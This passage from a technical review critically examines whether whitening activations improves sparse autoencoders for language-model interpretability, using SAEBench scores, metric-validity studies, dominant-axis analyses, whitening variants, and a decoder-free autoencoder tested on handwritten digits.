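- Sparse probing chooses the feature that best separates examples of a known concept from other examples, such as texts in one language from texts in others. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature.
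- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant clue, such as gender when predicting profession. It deletes the 20 features most closely tied to the clue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the 20 features most important for recognising one class. The score is high if accuracy falls for that class and not for the others.

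The table gives the averages over both models and all settings.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

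Every change was statistically significant for ReLU autoencoders. Whitening improved sparse probing by the same amount for Top-K autoencoders, but their changes in the last two rows were not significant. Whitened ReLU autoencoders also scored below plain Top-K ones on both of those measures, so switching from plain ReLU to plain Top-K would have raised these scores more than whitening did. Top-K also reconstructs the activations better. The paper's headline figure, a 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation, is so large mostly because the starting score was close to zero.

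The paper reports 24 ReLU and 16 Top-K configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the settings it lists give only half as many. Two models, two dictionary sizes and three penalties make 12 ReLU configurations, and using two values of k instead of the penalties makes 8 for Top-K. The reported figures fit if they already count the whitened and unwhitened versions separately, in which case the averages are over 12 and 8 pairs.

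A more serious weakness of the ReLU comparison is that the same L1 coefficient probably leaves a different number of features active with and without whitening, because whitening changes the activation that a given contribution needs, as calculated above. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their scores depend strongly on the number of active features, and recommend comparing methods across a range of sparsity levels. Targeted probe perturbation, for instance, tends to rise when more features are active. Saraswatula and Klindt did not report this number for their ReLU autoencoders. Their Top-K results are the fairer test because Top-K directly caps the number of active features, and only sparse probing improved in those results.

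They suggest that ReLU autoencoders gain more because they can spread a concept over features of varying strength, while Top-K autoencoders discard the weaker features. This may be right, but unequal sparsity could produce the same pattern. The learning rate may also matter, since it was one-sixth of the rate used by Karvonen and colleagues, and slower training could leave the unwhitened autoencoders further from their best performance.

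### Do the scores measure better features?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the measures themselves and recommended against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. One test used artificial activations with known features. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores with ten features deleted had almost no relation to how well an autoencoder had recovered the true directions. With 50 or more deletions, the score fell as training progressed in every autoencoder Chanin tracked on Gemma-2-2B.

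The two measures with the largest percentage gains are invalid, so even a real change in them is poor evidence for better features. Random noise is a smaller problem. When Chanin scored one autoencoder five times, targeted probe perturbation with 20 deletions averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The gain of 0.078 for whitened ReLU autoencoders, averaged over many pairs, is too large to be noise of this kind.

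The improvement in sparse probing is the most credible result for whitened autoencoders. On the artificial activations, the one-feature probing score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the recovery of the true directions, for single features within the dictionary's range. Repeated runs varied by about 0.009, much less than the gain of 0.055 from whitening.

Even so, a feature can get a high probing score without being monosemantic. A feature that responds to French and to recipes could separate French from other languages well, as long as the test contains no recipes. The score also depends only on the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, which ruins the reconstruction, the five-feature score stayed at 0.86. An autoencoder with random weights reached 0.74. SAEBench includes a more direct test of readability, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts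 which texts will activate it, but Saraswatula and Klindt did not report its results.

### One dominant axis and many weak ones

Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction was poorer because their autoencoders used part of their capacity on weak, noisy directions that whitening had amplified. They propose adding a denoising step.

The whitening matrix contains some error because it was estimated from a finite sample of 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma. For independent samples of well-behaved data, random matrix theory predicts that the variances of the whitened activations on new text would range from about 0.7 to 1.5 for Pythia and 0.6 to 1.9 for Gemma, instead of all being 1. This error is modest, but activations from neighbouring tokens are not independent, and extreme values would increase it.

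In many language models, a few tokens produce huge activations in a few dimensions, so one principal axis can hold most of a layer's variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one axis held 93.4% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-160M and 78.1% in Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder that reproduces this axis well can have a high explained variance and still miss much of the variation along the other axes.

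Delisle and Tan also ran the closest follow-up to the whitening experiments. They trained Top-K autoencoders with k = 64 on four models, from three random starts each, and compared PCA whitening with a simpler step that removes only the main axis and adds it back at the end. The table shows the change in reconstruction error relative to a standard autoencoder.

| Model | Share of variance on main axis | Total error, whitened | Error outside main axis, whitened | Error outside main axis, main axis removed |
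|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | +13% | −1.6% | −1.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | +5% | −1.4% | −1.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | +142% | −39.4% | −37.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | +12% | +1.2% | −1.2% |

Whitening increased the total error in all four models, which agrees with the lower explained variance on SAEBench. Error outside the main axis hardly changed in three models and fell sharply in Qwen. The extra error therefore came almost entirely from the main axis in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, and mostly from it in Gemma. Capacity wasted on noise therefore cannot be the main cause in these runs. Removing one axis also gave the rest of the activations nearly all the benefit that whitening did.

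The constant ε probably explains this similarity in Qwen. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. Qwen's layer has 3,584 dimensions, and all but one of them together hold about 0.1% of the variance, so their average variance is about 300 times smaller than ε. After whitening, a dimension with that average variance has a variance of about 0.003 instead of 1. This version of whitening mainly shrinks the dominant axis relative to the others and does little to equalise the weak ones, so it is not a strict test of the risk that full whitening amplifies noise.

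The experiment included no interpretability scores for whitening, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gain in sparse probing. But when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant axis, average probing accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model they tested. This suggests that the five-point gain from whitening did not come only from shrinking that axis, although their probes used 20 features instead of one.

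### PCA, ZCA or Cholesky

The choice of whitening method matters much less for a sparse autoencoder than for a whitening layer, because people interpret the dictionary's features rather than the whitened dimensions. Replacing the whitening matrix W with QW, for any rotation Q, rotates the autoencoder's input. If the encoder A becomes AQᵀ and the decoder D becomes QD, the feature activations, the lengths of the decoder's columns, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty all stay the same. PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening therefore have equally good solutions with identical features. PCA's problem with swapping axes doesn't arise either, because W stays fixed.

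Training may still reach different solutions with different whitening methods, because the Adam optimiser treats the input axes differently from other directions, and each method sets these axes differently. Saraswatula and Klindt tested only PCA whitening on language models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their simulation used the ZCA formula but called it PCA, though a rotation there only shifts both dictionary angles by the same amount.

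### An autoencoder with decorrelation and no decoder

A decorrelation penalty can also replace part of the autoencoder. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, argues that the decoder and the L1 penalty mainly prevent dead and duplicate features, and that a loss function can do this directly. The resulting network has one linear layer followed by a ReLU. Its outputs d₁, d₂, … represent distances from learned prototypes, so a low value means a good match. The loss is

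−log(e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂) + …) − (sum of the log variances) + ‖R − I‖²,

where R is the correlation matrix of the outputs. The first term is low if at least one prototype matches the input. The second prevents constant outputs, and the third penalises correlation.

Oursland tested this on handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 64 units, so the test involved neither a language model nor more features than dimensions. With the first term alone, all 64 units died. Adding the variance term kept them alive but left them highly redundant, with ‖R − I‖² at 1,875. The decorrelation term reduced this to 29, which means the typical size of a correlation between two units fell from about 0.68 to 0.08. This shows that the penalty works, though redundancy was measured with the same quantity that the penalty minimizes.

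A linear classifier reached 93.4% accuracy on the 64 outputs, compared with 90.3% on the features of a standard L1 autoencoder of the same size and about 92% on the raw pixels. Only 27% of the outputs were nonzero for an average image, compared with 50% for the L1 autoencoder, even though the loss has no sparsity penalty. But an output of zero means a close match in this model, so an average image would closely match 47 of the 64 prototypes. This does not fit the claim that each prototype specialises in its own part of the data.

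The new network's weights looked like digits, while the L1 autoencoder's encoder weights looked mostly like noise. This comparison favours the new network, because an autoencoder's decoder can hold the structure that its encoder lacks, as Oursland points out. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation. Training with only the variance and decorrelation terms gave almost the same redundancy, 28, and Oursland describes the result as whitening. Oursland doesn't show the weights or report classification accuracy for that version, so the digit-like prototypes may well depend on the matching term.
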